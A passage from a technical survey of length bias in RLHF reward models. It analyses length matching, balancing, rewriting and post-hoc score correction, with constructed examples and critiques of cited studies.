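The length term g cancels in exactly matched pairs, so a model can fit them equally well whether it favours long responses, penalizes them or ignores them. Prompt terms cancel in the same way, but g matters later because the trained model will score responses of unequal length.

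The outcome then depends partly on where training starts. In a linear model, the length weight stays at zero if it starts there and stays positive if it starts positive. Real reward models may not start neutral. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), a study of reward models given further training on harmful answers, found that scores from the original reward model already had a rank correlation of 0.34 with length. Exactly matched pairs would give such a model no direct training signal to change.

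The effect of matching also depends on features that correlate with length. If the better of two equally long responses tends to have more headings, the reward model learns to reward headings, and so may still favor longer responses, which usually have more of them. Even when lengths match, formatting can reveal the source of a response, as in the OLMo2 pairing that Curci and colleagues examined.

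To learn that length is irrelevant, a reward model needs pairs that differ in length but not in quality, like the ties that Moya and colleagues added. Matching doesn't supply such pairs, because the responses it pairs have the same length and differ in quality.

*Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025) matches lengths exactly without discarding any pairs, by cutting the longer response to the length of the shorter one. With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, this raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval score after DPO from 12.9 to 24.7. With SimPO, a variant of DPO that already averages over a response's length, it rose from 20.0 to 24.2.

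But truncation may replace one cue with another. The longer response now breaks off while the shorter one is complete, so if longer responses won 60% of the original pairs, unfinished ones win 60% of the new pairs. Cutting both responses to 75% of the shorter one's length removes this cue because both are then unfinished. Scores were slightly higher with this method, at 26.7 and 24.5. The labels still refer to the complete responses, so an answer may have won because of a conclusion that truncation removed.

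### Limits on the length difference

Exact matches are rare, so developers usually limit the difference in length instead. *Video Understanding Reward Modeling* (2026) pairs two responses only if the difference in word count, divided by the shorter response's word count, is below a threshold. *Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks via Rubric-based Self-play on Pre-training Text* (2026) drops pairs that differ by more than 100 words. It aims for pairs that differ as much as possible in quality and as little as possible in irrelevant features. A fixed limit like this is loose for short responses because it allows pairing a 50-word answer with a 150-word one.

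In a constructed example of what a limit does, a strong model's responses average 400 words and a weak model's average 200. Both lengths are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 100 words, and they are independent. An accurate rater picks the strong model's response 70% of the time, regardless of length.

| Largest difference allowed | Pairs kept | Strong model's response is longer | Longer response wins | Average lead of chosen response |
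|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100% | 92% | 67% | 80 words |
| 100 words | 22% | 72% | 59% | 12 words |
| 20 words | 4% | 55% | 52% | 0.5 words |

With or without the limit, each extra word of difference adds 0.02 to the log-odds that the longer response came from the strong model. The longer response came from the strong model in 88% of pairs that differ by 100 words and in 55% of pairs that differ by 10 words.

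The 20-word limit removes the pairs in which length is most informative, so learning this relation reduces a reward model's loss by less. Early in training, the weight on length grows in proportion to how much longer the chosen response is on average, which the limit cuts from 80 words to half a word. A model trained for a single pass may hardly learn the relation, but it would still learn it with enough pairs and training.

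The 100-word limit is much weaker. It discards 78% of the pairs, but the longer response still wins 59% of those that remain.

### Which pairs survive

The pairs left after matching are not typical of either model. In the example, responses in equal-length pairs average 300 words, which is 100 more than the weak model usually writes and 100 fewer than the strong model does. Only about one in six of the weak model's responses is that long.

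These unusual responses may also be unusual in quality. In the earlier analysis of Yin and colleagues' data, length and score had a correlation of about 0.28 among one model's responses to the same prompt. If quality follows the same pattern, the strong model's remaining responses would be 0.28 standard deviations worse than its average, and the weak model's would be 0.28 better than its average. A quality gap of one standard deviation between the models would shrink to 0.44, leaving less for the reward model to learn from.

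The gap could widen instead if the weak model's long responses are mostly repetition. The labels would then be easy to predict, but the reward model would learn to spot repetition rather than judge ordinary answers.

Matching also changes the mix of prompts. Two models are likely to write equally long responses when the prompt fixes the length, as with a translation or a request for exactly 100 words. They are less likely to do so for an open question, where a length heuristic can have more influence.

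Matching discards fewer pairs when both responses come from one model. If the two average lengths in the example were equal, 52% of pairs would fall within the 100-word limit and 11% within the 20-word limit.

### The 100-token limit in Olmo 3

*Olmo 3* describes a limit on length differences in the preference data for its Instruct model, which answers ordinary requests without a long chain of reasoning. Chosen responses were often much longer than rejected ones. Where a GPT judge had picked the chosen response, it was more than 538 tokens longer in a fifth of the pairs. Where the larger model's response was assumed to be better, it was more than 564 tokens longer in a fifth of the pairs.

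The developers attributed this to judges that prefer longer responses and to larger models that write more, so they required the two responses in each single-turn or multi-turn chat pair to differ in length by at most 100 tokens. They did not limit the other pairs, since extra length is useful for reasoning. To choose the cutoff, they trained models on datasets with different limits and compared benchmark scores, response lengths and their own impressions of the answers.

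The limit probably removed a large share of the pairs it applied to. When Curci and colleagues tested the Qwen3 pairing that the developers used, the larger model's response was longer by a median of 524 characters. At about four characters per token, that is roughly 130 tokens, so more than half of such pairs would exceed the limit.

After DPO, the model trained with the length limit wrote much shorter responses and scored lower on mathematics benchmarks, where writing out more steps helps. In informal tests, however, the developers almost always preferred its answers. When they trained the models further with reinforcement learning, this model trained more steadily and ended up performing better. The developers suggest that a concise model makes better use of the fixed number of tokens allowed per response, which was 8,000 for the 7-billion-parameter model.

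These results support using the limit to get a concise and capable model. They are weaker evidence about the length heuristic, because a model can write less for many reasons. The limit also changed the number of pairs, the mix of prompts and the typical quality gap, any of which could have affected the outcome.

### How balancing creates a penalty for length

In the earlier example of 1,000 pairs, an accurate rater compared responses from a strong, wordy model (A) and a weak one (B), and the longer response won 620 times. To balance the data, a developer randomly removes 240 of those wins, leaving 380 for longer responses and 380 for shorter ones. The table shows the effect of this procedure here and in the comparison case, where the models are equally good but the raters prefer longer responses.

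| | Accurate rater, unequal models | Raters who like length, equal models |
|---|---|---|
| A wins when its response is longer, before balancing | 70% | 62% |
| A wins when its response is longer, after | 59% | 50% |
| A wins when its response is shorter, before | 70% | 38% |
| A wins when its response is shorter, after | 79% | 50% |
| γ with the θ terms, before | 0 | 0.49 |
| γ with the θ terms, after | −0.49 | 0 |

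Keeping only 380 of every 620 wins by longer responses lowers the log-odds of a longer response winning by 0.49, whatever the reason for those wins. If raters prefer longer responses, this exactly cancels their preference. If raters are accurate, they have no such preference, and the filtering introduces a penalty on length. The strong model then wins less often when its response is longer. A reward model that can detect the strong model's better work will fit these labels best by giving longer responses lower scores.

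A reward model that can't judge quality at all will not learn this penalty, because length alone no longer predicts anything. For models in between, let s again be the imperfect reading of the difference in quality. Balancing changes the log-odds to

logit P(A wins | s, length) − logit P(A wins | length),

where both terms refer to the original data. The next table applies this to the earlier constructed example with a correlation of 0.5 between quality and length. One response is a standard deviation longer than the other, and the reward model reads them as equally good.

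| Misreading τ² | Longer response wins, original data | Longer response wins, balanced data |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 61% | 38% |
| 1 | 67% | 44% |
| 4 | 70% | 48% |

Balancing nearly removes the length heuristic from a reward model that judges quality poorly, but in one that judges quality well, it replaces the preference for longer responses with a length penalty about as strong. Better reward models are therefore more likely to be overcorrected, although they also give quality more weight, so length decides fewer of their comparisons.

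Moya and colleagues' theory leads to the same conclusion. Their formula for the weight on an irrelevant feature takes a term for how far chosen responses exceed rejected ones on that feature and subtracts a term for the feature's correlation with quality. Balancing sets the first term to zero but leaves some of the correlation, because longer responses still win by wider margins in quality than shorter ones do. The weight on length therefore becomes negative. If the correlation in the original data is 0.5, the weight on length is about −0.2 times the weight on quality. The same problem can arise if a developer equalises only the average lengths of chosen and rejected responses, as Wang and colleagues did in their test on safety data.

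Combining balanced sampling with a length penalty in the training loss, as *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) does, may correct for the same effect twice and make matters worse. A length penalty can overcorrect even without balancing. Ferrara and colleagues found that after ordinary DPO, two language models had a preference for the longer response, of 0.13 for the small model and 0.09 for the large one. After DPO with a length penalty, both had a preference of 0.04 for the shorter response.

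### Data experiments from 2023

Singhal and colleagues tested balancing on three datasets. WebGPT contains human judgments of long answers to questions, Stack contains answers to technical questions labelled by upvotes, and RLCD contains dialogue from a model given contrasting prompts. The researchers sorted pairs by length difference into bins 10 tokens wide, then removed pairs until the longer response was preferred in half of the pairs in each bin. They trained 7-billion-parameter reward models on the remaining pairs.

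The correlation in the table is between reward and length among eight responses to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. Accuracy is on held-out pairs.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length-heuristic agreement before balancing | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation, ordinary training | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Correlation, balanced data | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.62 |
| Accuracy, ordinary training | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
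| Accuracy, balanced data | 52.6% | 61.9% | 73.1% |

On WebGPT and Stack, balancing slightly reversed the correlation and lowered accuracy by eight or nine points. Some loss is expected, because a model that ignores length can't use a cue that works on the held-out pairs. But on WebGPT, always choosing the longer response would be right only 5.7 points more often than chance, so losing that cue can't explain the whole 8.9-point drop. A penalty for length may have contributed. The balanced WebGPT model was barely more accurate than chance, though, so it may just have failed to learn much.

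RLCD's correlation hardly changed. After balancing, length alone no longer predicts the label, but features that go with length, such as the number of suggestions in a reply, may still predict it. The correlation may also be partly justified, because RLCD's responses averaged only 45 tokens, and a longer reply may well be more helpful when replies are that short.

None of the three datasets had raters known to be accurate, so the results can't show how much of the original length bias came from sampling.

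In a different change to the data, Singhal and colleagues added 25% more pairs. In each added pair, the chosen response was one originally rejected for that prompt, and the rejected response was one originally chosen for another prompt. Accuracy stayed at 80% on RLCD and rose to 62.5% on WebGPT and 72.6% on Stack, while the correlations with length fell to between 0.35 and 0.43.

These extra pairs were not designed to target length, but they may have done so indirectly. Chosen responses tend to be longer, so in the added pairs the longer response will often be the off-topic one and be labelled as rejected. The reward model can predict these labels from relevance, and it learns that the longer response is sometimes the worse one. The remaining correlation was still substantial. An off-topic response is also much easier to recognise than a slightly worse one.

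### Confident mistakes follow length

To find out why length had such influence, Singhal and colleagues trained each reward model for five passes over the data. For every training pair, they recorded how far the model scored the chosen response above the rejected one, averaged over all passes but the first. They then grouped the pairs by this average margin and measured length-heuristic agreement in each group.

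Most leads were close to zero, so the models learned little from most pairs. When they predicted confidently, they usually favored the longer response, which had won in most of the pairs they got right and lost in most of those they got wrong.

Singhal and colleagues suggest that a small set of easy pairs, in which the longer response wins, disproportionately influences training. When they removed easy pairs by training only on the low-confidence data, roughly half of the total, the correlation with length was still 0.67 on WebGPT and 0.57 on RLCD. It fell to 0.31 on Stack, but accuracy there dropped by more than ten points.

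The pattern also fits the earlier explanation that a reward model relies on length when it judges quality poorly. A modestly larger version, with 13 billion parameters, was only slightly more accurate.

*Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) compared language models trained with DPO on UltraFeedback pairs in which the chosen response was longer, on pairs in which it was shorter, and on both together. Training on both gave the best average score, while ordinary DPO collapsed when every chosen response was shorter. Examples of short, good responses therefore seem to help when added to the rest of the data, but not when they replace it.

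### Accuracy when the longer response wins

Balancing has also lowered accuracy in more recent tests. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, repeated the balancing on WebGPT with a reward model built on Vicuna-7B. The correlation between reward and length fell from 0.51 to −0.11, and accuracy fell from 62.2% to 59.1%. Accuracy fell by 3.6 points with a Llama 3 model and by 5.7 points with a larger Vicuna. Accuracy hardly changed on one other dataset, drawn from Anthropic's HH-RLHF.

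The researchers argue that balancing ignores how much detail each prompt calls for, and they report error rates for two groups of pairs:

| Reward model | Errors when the longer response was chosen | Errors when the shorter response was chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 19% | 64% |
| Balanced data | 44% | 37% |
| Bu and colleagues' method | 30% | 47% |

They call the pairs in the middle column "length-sensitive" only because the longer response won, not because the prompts called for long answers. If a wordy model gives a correct answer and a terse model gives a wrong one, the pair counts as length-sensitive even if the prompt needed only one sentence. The extra errors show that the balanced model did worse when longer responses won, but they don't show that people wanted length in those cases.

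The error rates suggest overcorrection, because the balanced model was less accurate when the longer response won. If quality and length are correlated, even a reward model that ignores length should be slightly more accurate in those pairs, since longer responses tend to win by wider margins than shorter ones. In the constructed example with a correlation of 0.5 and τ² = 1, a model that uses only its reading of quality would be right in 77% of the pairs where the longer response wins and 70% of the others.

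The balanced reward model's effect on a language model also suggests that it favours short responses. Reinforcement learning with the ordinary reward model made responses 32% longer, while training with the balanced one made them 37% shorter. GPT-4o preferred the responses from ordinary training in 45% of comparisons and those from balanced training in 25%. GPT-4o may itself favour longer answers, but a neutral reward model would probably shorten responses this much only if many of the original words were padding.

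Bu and colleagues' own method trains separate scores for quality and length, then uses the prompt to set the weight of the length score. Its accuracy was 63.2%, slightly higher than with ordinary training. The improvement could come from learning when people want detail, or from learning on which prompts the better models happened to write more. The labels do not distinguish the two.

Splitting test pairs by which response is longer is still a useful check. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* does this because a reward model that relies on length will score well on one group without judging quality. A single accuracy figure would hide both that reliance and an overcorrection.

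### Reweighting by length alone

The strongest example of overcorrection comes from a length-only baseline in *Patterning in Practice*. The paper's main method, patterning, estimates how each training pair affects a reward model's benchmark performance, then reweights the pairs and trains again. Its weights tended to be lower when the chosen response was longer, so the paper tested whether length alone would work as well.

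The experiments used 74,508 preference pairs and the RM-Bench benchmark. In RM-Bench's Easy comparisons, the correct response is longer or more heavily formatted than the incorrect one, and the reverse is true in its Hard comparisons. RewardBench 2 served as a broader test of accuracy.

| | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.6% | 70.0% | 42.0% | 74.0% |
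| Patterning | 74.0% | 68.7% | 54.3% | 72.5% |
| Reweighting by length alone | 46.3% | 66.7% | 72.0% | 64.6% |

Reweighting by length reversed the bias. The reward model became much better at recognising correct answers when they were short and plain, but did worse than chance when they were longer or more formatted. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by 9.4 points.

This baseline was a harsh version of length reweighting. The researchers scaled its weights to match patterning's, and the formula gives a negative weight once the chosen response's length lead is about 0.4 standard deviations above average. In patterning, a negative weight means swapping the pair's labels, so the baseline would have trained on many reversed judgments. The researchers ran it only once and note that a gentler setting might work better, so the result shows only that length reweighting can overshoot badly.

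Patterning itself did poorly on pairs whose longer response was rightly chosen. For example, a question about killing an enemy in a video game sounds dangerous but is harmless, so a full answer is better than a brief refusal. On the Easy comparisons with prompts of this type, accuracy fell from 96% to 52%. The researchers traced most of the fall to 2,112 training pairs in which a long answer had beaten a short refusal. When they restored those pairs to their normal weight, accuracy rose to 83%, with no loss on the Hard comparisons overall.

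Reward models trained on carefully curated data can do much better on this benchmark. The best model in the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, which draws on a pool of 40 million pairs, scores 97.6% on Easy and 93.5% on Hard. But a small gap on one benchmark does not guarantee neutrality toward length on another. *One Bias After Another* tested reward models on mathematics, including three smaller or earlier models from that series, and found that some newer models gave lower scores to wordy solutions. This penalty made several of them more likely to prefer incorrect answers, which averaged 184 words, when the correct answers averaged 477 words than when they averaged 171. The researchers link the penalty to curation meant to remove the preference for verbosity, but they did not check this by retraining the models on uncurated data.

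### Selecting pairs by author instead of by winner

Balancing creates a penalty because it removes pairs according to which response won. A developer who knows which model wrote each response can avoid this. In the 1,000-pair example, the strong model's response is longer in 800 pairs and shorter in 200. The developer can keep all 200 pairs where it is shorter and a random 200 where it is longer, without looking at the labels. The strong model then wins about 140 pairs in each group, so the longer response wins about 140 + 60 = 200 of the remaining 400 pairs, or 50%. The strong model still wins 70% of the time, whether its response is longer or shorter.

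This approach keeps only 400 pairs, compared with 760 for balancing by winner. The developer could instead keep every pair and give each of the 200 rarer ones four times the weight, but the result would depend heavily on a small number of labels. The developer should also select pairs separately for each kind of prompt, because opposite length differences in mathematics and programming could otherwise cancel out in the total.

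Selecting pairs by author leaves in place any preference the raters have for length and any correlation between length and quality within one model's responses. The share of pairs it discards depends on how often the weaker model writes the longer response. In Curci and colleagues' Gemma2 pairing, the larger model's response was longer 87% of the time, so a developer could keep only about a quarter of the pairs.

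## Rewriting responses to change only their length, and correcting scores after training

A developer who filters sampled pairs can only use comparisons that the generators happened to produce. If a wordy model almost never writes a short, good answer, filtering will rarely find one. The developer can instead have a language model create the missing response by shortening the good answer or padding the bad one, or can leave the pairs alone and correct the reward model's scores after training. Both approaches depend on an assumption about how much of the link between length and reward reflects real quality.

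### Same content at another length

*Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2026) uses two kinds of rewrite. The first keeps a response's meaning but changes its length, by adding or removing filler, repeating a point, paraphrasing or changing the format. The second keeps the length but changes the content. In one example, a rewrite of the first kind lengthens a response about a singer's albums by adding remarks about how fascinating his career is, while one of the second kind, of similar length to the original, calls his fourth album his fifth.

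They began with 699,000 preference pairs and kept those in which the chosen response was clearly longer. They then sampled 50,000 of these and had GPT-4o-mini write roughly 945,000 variants. Responses are grouped into five bins by length, and two responses in the same bin count as equally long. The bins are wide. One covers 204 to 377 tokens, and the bin for the longest responses covers 377 to 5,220.

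Kim and colleagues discard the original labels and use a reference reward model to label the new pairs. Suppose it scores response A above the shorter response B. GPT-4o-mini rewrites A at B's length, giving A′, and the reward model compares A′ with B. If B scores higher, the preference has flipped. When more than half of a pair's rewrites cause a flip, the researchers conclude that the reward model had preferred A for its length. They add the flipped comparisons to the training data, with B chosen over A′, along with pairs in which A beats a rewrite of similar length with altered content.

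About 47% of the pairs met this test for length bias, which produced 412,286 training pairs. But whether B should be ranked above A′ depends on why the reward model gave longer responses higher scores.

In the constructed example where quality and length have a correlation of 0.5 and τ² = 1, the reward model gives its reading of quality a weight of 0.43 and length a weight of 0.29. If A′ is exactly as good as A and gets the same quality reading, a flip means that B had the higher quality reading but A's extra length had put it ahead. Since the combined score was the best estimate of quality, A is more likely than not to be the better response. The probability is 60%, so 60% of the flipped labels would be wrong.

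If length were unrelated to quality and the reward model had learned the same weights from raters who like length, B would be better in about 60% of the flips. Relabelling therefore suits biased raters but not accurate raters with confounded sampling. With accurate raters, a developer could keep the original label, because a rewrite that preserves A's quality should still beat B if A did.

The pairs with altered content can also have wrong labels. One of the prompts for these rewrites is an instruction to elaborate, and the example given adds the names of hit songs. Added detail may improve a response, but the original still gets the "chosen" label.

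### Less length bias, or less judgment

The table compares a three-billion-parameter reward model before and after full training on the new pairs. The first row uses Chatbot Arena votes in which the winning response was shorter by at least two bins.

| Test | Before | After | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena pairs won by the shorter response | 24.9% | 49.3% | 50% |
| RewardBench | 48.6% | 50.6% | 50% |
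| RewardBench 2, average of five categories | 29.3% | 27.6% | 25% |

The paper gives 25.0% as the original model's RewardBench 2 average, but its five category scores average 29.3%.

Kim and colleagues interpret the first row as a large reduction in length bias with no loss of general performance. But a model that scored responses at random would also get about 50% on the first two tests. The trained model was not scoring at random, since it got 46% on the factuality part of RewardBench 2, where guessing gets 25%. Even so, it may have stopped favouring long responses partly because it became less able to distinguish between responses.

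Training a language model on the new reward gave more encouraging results. The model's length-controlled win rate against Llama-2-7B-chat was about 37%, compared with 19% after training on the original reward. Its uncorrected win rate also rose slightly, although its responses were about half as long. The new reward therefore seems to contain useful information about this language model's responses.

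The new pairs are also limited because their two responses have roughly equal lengths, so a bonus for length nearly cancels, as it does in length matching. The developer could use the rewrites to teach neutrality about length more directly by pairing A with a padded version of A and treating the two as tied.

### Adding a length instruction to the prompt

Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, rewrite the prompt and leave the response unchanged. To test how much ordinary reward models use the prompt, they first replaced each prompt in a test set with an empty one or one from another pair. The models still preferred the same response in 85% to 92% of cases, and their accuracy hardly changed, staying between 56% and 65%. Always choosing the longer response would have scored about 60%.

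Their method creates two new comparisons from each original pair. For the chosen response, they add to the prompt a length limit that the response breaks, such as a 100-word maximum for a 150-word response. The response should score higher without the limit than with it. For the rejected response, they add a limit that the response meets, and it should score higher with the limit than without it.

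The first label is correct by construction, regardless of the raters or generators. The second is more of a convention, since meeting an extra request doesn't obviously make a response better than it was without the request. But when Cai and colleagues left out the second kind of comparison, the reward model gave responses lower scores whenever the prompt contained a limit, even if they met it. Training on only one kind also removed most of the improvement in judging quality.

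Each new comparison has the same response on both sides, so a fixed bonus for length cancels, as it does in exactly matched pairs. The new pairs give no direct signal against this bonus, and the original pairs, which stay in the training data, still favor it. Cai and colleagues suggest that learning to follow explicit limits gives the model a clearer notion of length, which reduces its bias. Another possibility is that the new comparisons force the model to use the prompt, since only the prompt differs between the two sides.

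To measure the effect, the study used GPT-4o to rewrite each test pair twice, once so that the better response was shorter and once so that it was longer. Across six base models, ordinary reward models picked the better response 54% to 61% of the time on this balanced test. The rate was 56% to 68% for ODIN, an earlier method that trains separate scores for length and quality, and 70% to 73% for the new method.

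They also rewrote good responses at three lengths while trying to preserve their meaning. The ordinary models' scores rose with length, while the new models' scores stayed nearly flat. This is more direct evidence of a weaker length heuristic because it compares versions of the same response.

The gain on the balanced test may have other causes as well. The new models were more accurate on that test than the best ordinary model was on the original test pairs (64%). The ordinary models may have relied on length so heavily that they neglected quality they could have recognised. GPT-4o's rewrites may also have made the quality differences easier to see.

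### What else a rewrite changes

Padding an answer can make its tone friendlier, introduce an error or bury the main point. Shortening it can remove a qualification that the user needed. Even a rewrite that keeps every fact may be worse to read, so two responses with the same content can differ in quality.

Kim and colleagues checked their rewrites with a classifier that judged whether two responses meant the same thing, and it kept more than 98% of them. However, they had trained the classifier on these same rewrites, labelling a pair "same meaning" if GPT-4o-mini had been told to preserve the meaning. The classifier could succeed by recognising which instruction GPT-4o-mini had been given, so the high pass rate is weak evidence that GPT-4o-mini preserved the meaning.

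The rewriting model also leaves traces of its own style. GPT-4o, for example, may tidy the grammar or add its usual phrases whether it is lengthening or shortening a response. If these changes raise the reward model's score, anyone who simply compares the rewrite with the original will attribute the increase to length.

One way to correct for this is to rewrite twice. Suppose a short answer scores 2.0 and its lengthened version scores 2.6. The developer has the same model shorten the lengthened version back to the original length, and the result scores 2.5. Comparing the original with the lengthened version gives an apparent length effect of 0.6. Comparing the two rewrites gives a length effect of only 0.1, because both include the other changes the model makes when it rewrites. Those changes account for the remaining 0.5.

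The correction works only if the second rewrite adds no more polish than the first. It can also correct for lost content. If shortening a long answer removes a fact and lengthening it again does not restore it, both rewrites lack the fact, so its absence does not affect the comparison between them. But the second rewrite may contain invented content to fill the space.

### Subtracting the average reward at each length

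Correcting the scores of a finished reward model avoids rewriting altogether. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, treat each score as the sum of a true reward and a bias that depends only on length. They collect many scored responses, estimate the average score at each length, and subtract it:

corrected score = r(x, y) − average score of responses about as long as y.

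The simplest version averages the scores of all responses within a fixed distance of y's length. The main version uses local regression. For each length, it fits a straight line to the scores of a share of the responses nearest to that length, giving closer responses more weight, and uses the line's value at that length. It then repeats the fit with less weight on outliers. Together, these values form a smooth curve. The method requires no new labels or training, and correcting 300,000 scores takes 30 seconds on one processor.

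Huang and colleagues applied local regression to the scores of 33 reward models on RewardBench. The average absolute correlation between reward and length fell from 0.29 to 0.02. Accuracy rose by 2.9 points on average, or by 3.1 when they first applied a fixed penalty per character. The penalty alone raised accuracy by 2.2 points. No model's accuracy fell by much more than one point with local regression.

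They also used the original and corrected rewards to label training pairs for DPO. With one Llama 3 model, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 42% with the original rewards to 51% with the corrected ones.

### When the subtraction removes quality

The method assumes that two responses have the same expected true quality, whatever their lengths. If longer responses are better on average, the assumption is false, and the average score at each length reflects quality as well as bias.

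The constructed example shows how much is lost. The reward model's score difference is 0.43s + 0.29ℓ, where s is its reading of the quality difference and ℓ is the length difference. On average s rises by 0.5 for each unit of ℓ, so the average score rises by 0.43 × 0.5 + 0.29 = 0.5. Subtracting that leaves

0.43s + 0.29ℓ − 0.5ℓ = 0.43s − 0.21ℓ.

The corrected model penalises length. If two responses are equally good, the one that is a standard deviation longer now scores 0.21 lower on average, whereas it scored 0.29 higher before the correction. In general, the corrected score is k(s − ρℓ), so the length penalty is always ρ times the weight on quality, even for a perfect reward model that has no length heuristic to remove.

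The table gives accuracy on pairs like those in training, with ρ = 0.5.

| Misreading τ² | Original score | Quality reading alone | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 83% |
| 0.25 | 86% | 85% | 77% |
| 1 | 77% | 75% | 69% |
| 4 | 71% | 65% | 61% |

If length and quality are unrelated in the responses used to estimate the curve, the average score rises by only 0.29 per unit of length. Subtracting this increase removes the heuristic exactly, even if the reward model learned it from confounded training pairs. This may be why the method did well on RewardBench, where a flat penalty for length also helped. A developer could try to meet the condition by estimating the curve from responses rewritten to vary in length but not in quality.

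Huang and colleagues recognise that their assumption can fail and suggest subtracting only a fraction of the curve. In the constructed example, the right fraction is 1 − k, which is 57% when τ² = 1 and zero for a perfect reward model. The reward scores don't determine this fraction, because it depends on how accurately the model measures quality. Finding it requires separate evidence from labels or rewrites.

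Estimating the curve from many models' pooled responses also makes the generator a confounder again. If better models write more, the average score rises with length partly because better models wrote the longer responses. Huang and colleagues pooled responses in this way for AlpacaEval, using 184 language models. AlpacaEval's own length correction avoids the problem by estimating each model's strength separately. The two corrections still gave similar rankings. With GPT-4 as the judge, Huang and colleagues' method raised the rank correlation with one version of the Chatbot Arena ranking from 0.93 to 0.97, the same as AlpacaEval's. Any quality the method subtracted along with length had little effect on the ranking of whole models.

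*One Bias After Another* warns that corrections based on data pooled across prompts may not carry over to choosing among several responses to a single prompt. A reward model's scores have no common baseline across prompts. Suppose that prompts range from greetings answered in 50 words to programming tasks answered in 400, and that the average score happens to rise steadily from 1 to 3 across that range. The correction then subtracts about 0.57 points for every extra 100 words, even if length has no effect on the scores of responses to the same prompt.

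### Fitting the curve during training

*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* uses a learned curve relating reward to length to change the reward model itself. It first trains an ordinary reward model, with whatever length bias the data produce. A second, much smaller network learns to predict the reward from the length of each response alone. Training then alternates between the two, eight steps at a time. The small network updates its prediction, and the reward model learns to fit the preference labels while keeping its scores uncorrelated with that prediction.

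The fitted curve rose almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in some cases fell slightly. A fixed penalty per word large enough to correct short responses would therefore penalize long ones too much. The paper presents its ability to fit a curve as an advantage over earlier methods that assume a straight line. Huang and colleagues' method can also follow a curve, because it fits a separate line around each length, although the paper includes it among those earlier methods.

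The experiments used human preferences from HH-RLHF, and the longer response had won in 58% of the test pairs.

| Reward model | All pairs | Longer response chosen | Shorter response chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, ordinary | 70.1% | 80.7% | 56.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, bias fitting | 69.8% | 73.6% | 65.7% |
| Gemma2 9B, ordinary | 66.4% | 80.9% | 47.6% |
| Gemma2 9B, bias fitting | 67.3% | 69.1% | 66.4% |

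Bias fitting greatly narrowed the gap between the two groups and barely changed overall accuracy. Accuracy stayed slightly higher when the longer response won, so there is no obvious sign of the overcorrection that balancing can cause.

Bias fitting is still designed to remove all correlation between reward and length, which is the wrong target if longer responses are better. In the constructed example, removing it completely would produce the same penalty as Huang and colleagues' subtraction. Bias fitting can leave some correlation, however, because the reward model is also trained to predict the labels, and accurate labels train it to reward quality.

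### Making correct answers longer

The mathematics test in *One Bias After Another* also relies on rewriting. The researchers had Llama 3.1 8B attempt each problem 100 times, then sampled one correct and one incorrect answer of similar length. The same model expanded the correct answer to almost three times its length. Each reward model then compared the incorrect answer with both versions of the correct one.

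All five reward models tested showed a statistically significant effect of length. The DeBERTa model, which favoured length, did no better than chance when the answers had ordinary lengths, but often preferred the correct answer when it was made longer. Without the shorter version for comparison, this preference would have looked like mathematical skill. The result also fits the earlier explanation that a reward model relies on length when it can't judge quality.

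Several of the four newer models (three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series and one from the Allen Institute for AI) showed the length penalty described earlier. The expanded answers differ from the originals in more than length, so some of the penalty could come from mistakes or confusing passages that the rewriting model introduced.

*One Bias After Another* then uses such rewrites to correct the reward models without retraining them. A reward model represents each response internally as a long list of numbers, h, before turning it into a score. The method averages h over the long correct answers and over the short correct answers, and takes the difference as the direction in which the representation changes with length. With p as that direction scaled to length 1, the correction removes the part of h that lies along it:

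h_corrected = h − (p · h)p.

The final layer then computes the score from the corrected representation. The procedure works whether the model favours or penalises length, because it removes the information about length. It narrowed the accuracy gaps in both kinds of model without reducing accuracy on the short answers.

This correction estimates the direction from answers to the same questions that are all meant to be correct, so it doesn't need Huang and colleagues' assumption that length and quality are unrelated among sampled responses. It does assume that the rewrites differ mainly in length and that a single direction captures most of the effect. If thoroughness or formatting changes with length, the direction will include some of that change, and features the direction misses can still influence the score.

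## What the length heuristic does when a policy is trained on the reward

Developers use a reward model mainly on responses that were not in its training pairs. Most come from the policy, the language model they are training to earn a high reward. In the collected pairs, longer responses tend to be better because better generators also write more. But the policy is a single generator and can write more without becoming more capable, in which case length no longer indicates quality.

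### From collected pairs to the policy's own responses

Reinforcement learning usually maximises the average reward minus a penalty, which is β times the policy's divergence from the reference model it started as. *Reward Bias Substitution* starts from a standard result, that the best policy under this objective reweights the reference model's responses:

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β).

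If the features of a response are normally distributed and the reward is a weighted sum of them, training the policy on the reward shifts each feature's average by that feature's covariance with the reward, divided by β.

In the constructed example, the reward model learned a score of 0.43s + 0.29ℓ from pairs in which length and quality had a correlation of 0.5. Suppose β = 1 and, among the reference model's responses, quality and length each have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is c. Training then raises average quality by 0.43 + 0.29c and average length by 0.29 + 0.43c. Without the length term in the reward, the gains would be 0.43 and 0.43c.

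| Correlation c in the policy's responses | Quality gain | Quality gain, no length term | Length gain | Length gain, no length term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| 0.1 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| −0.3 | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.16 | −0.13 |

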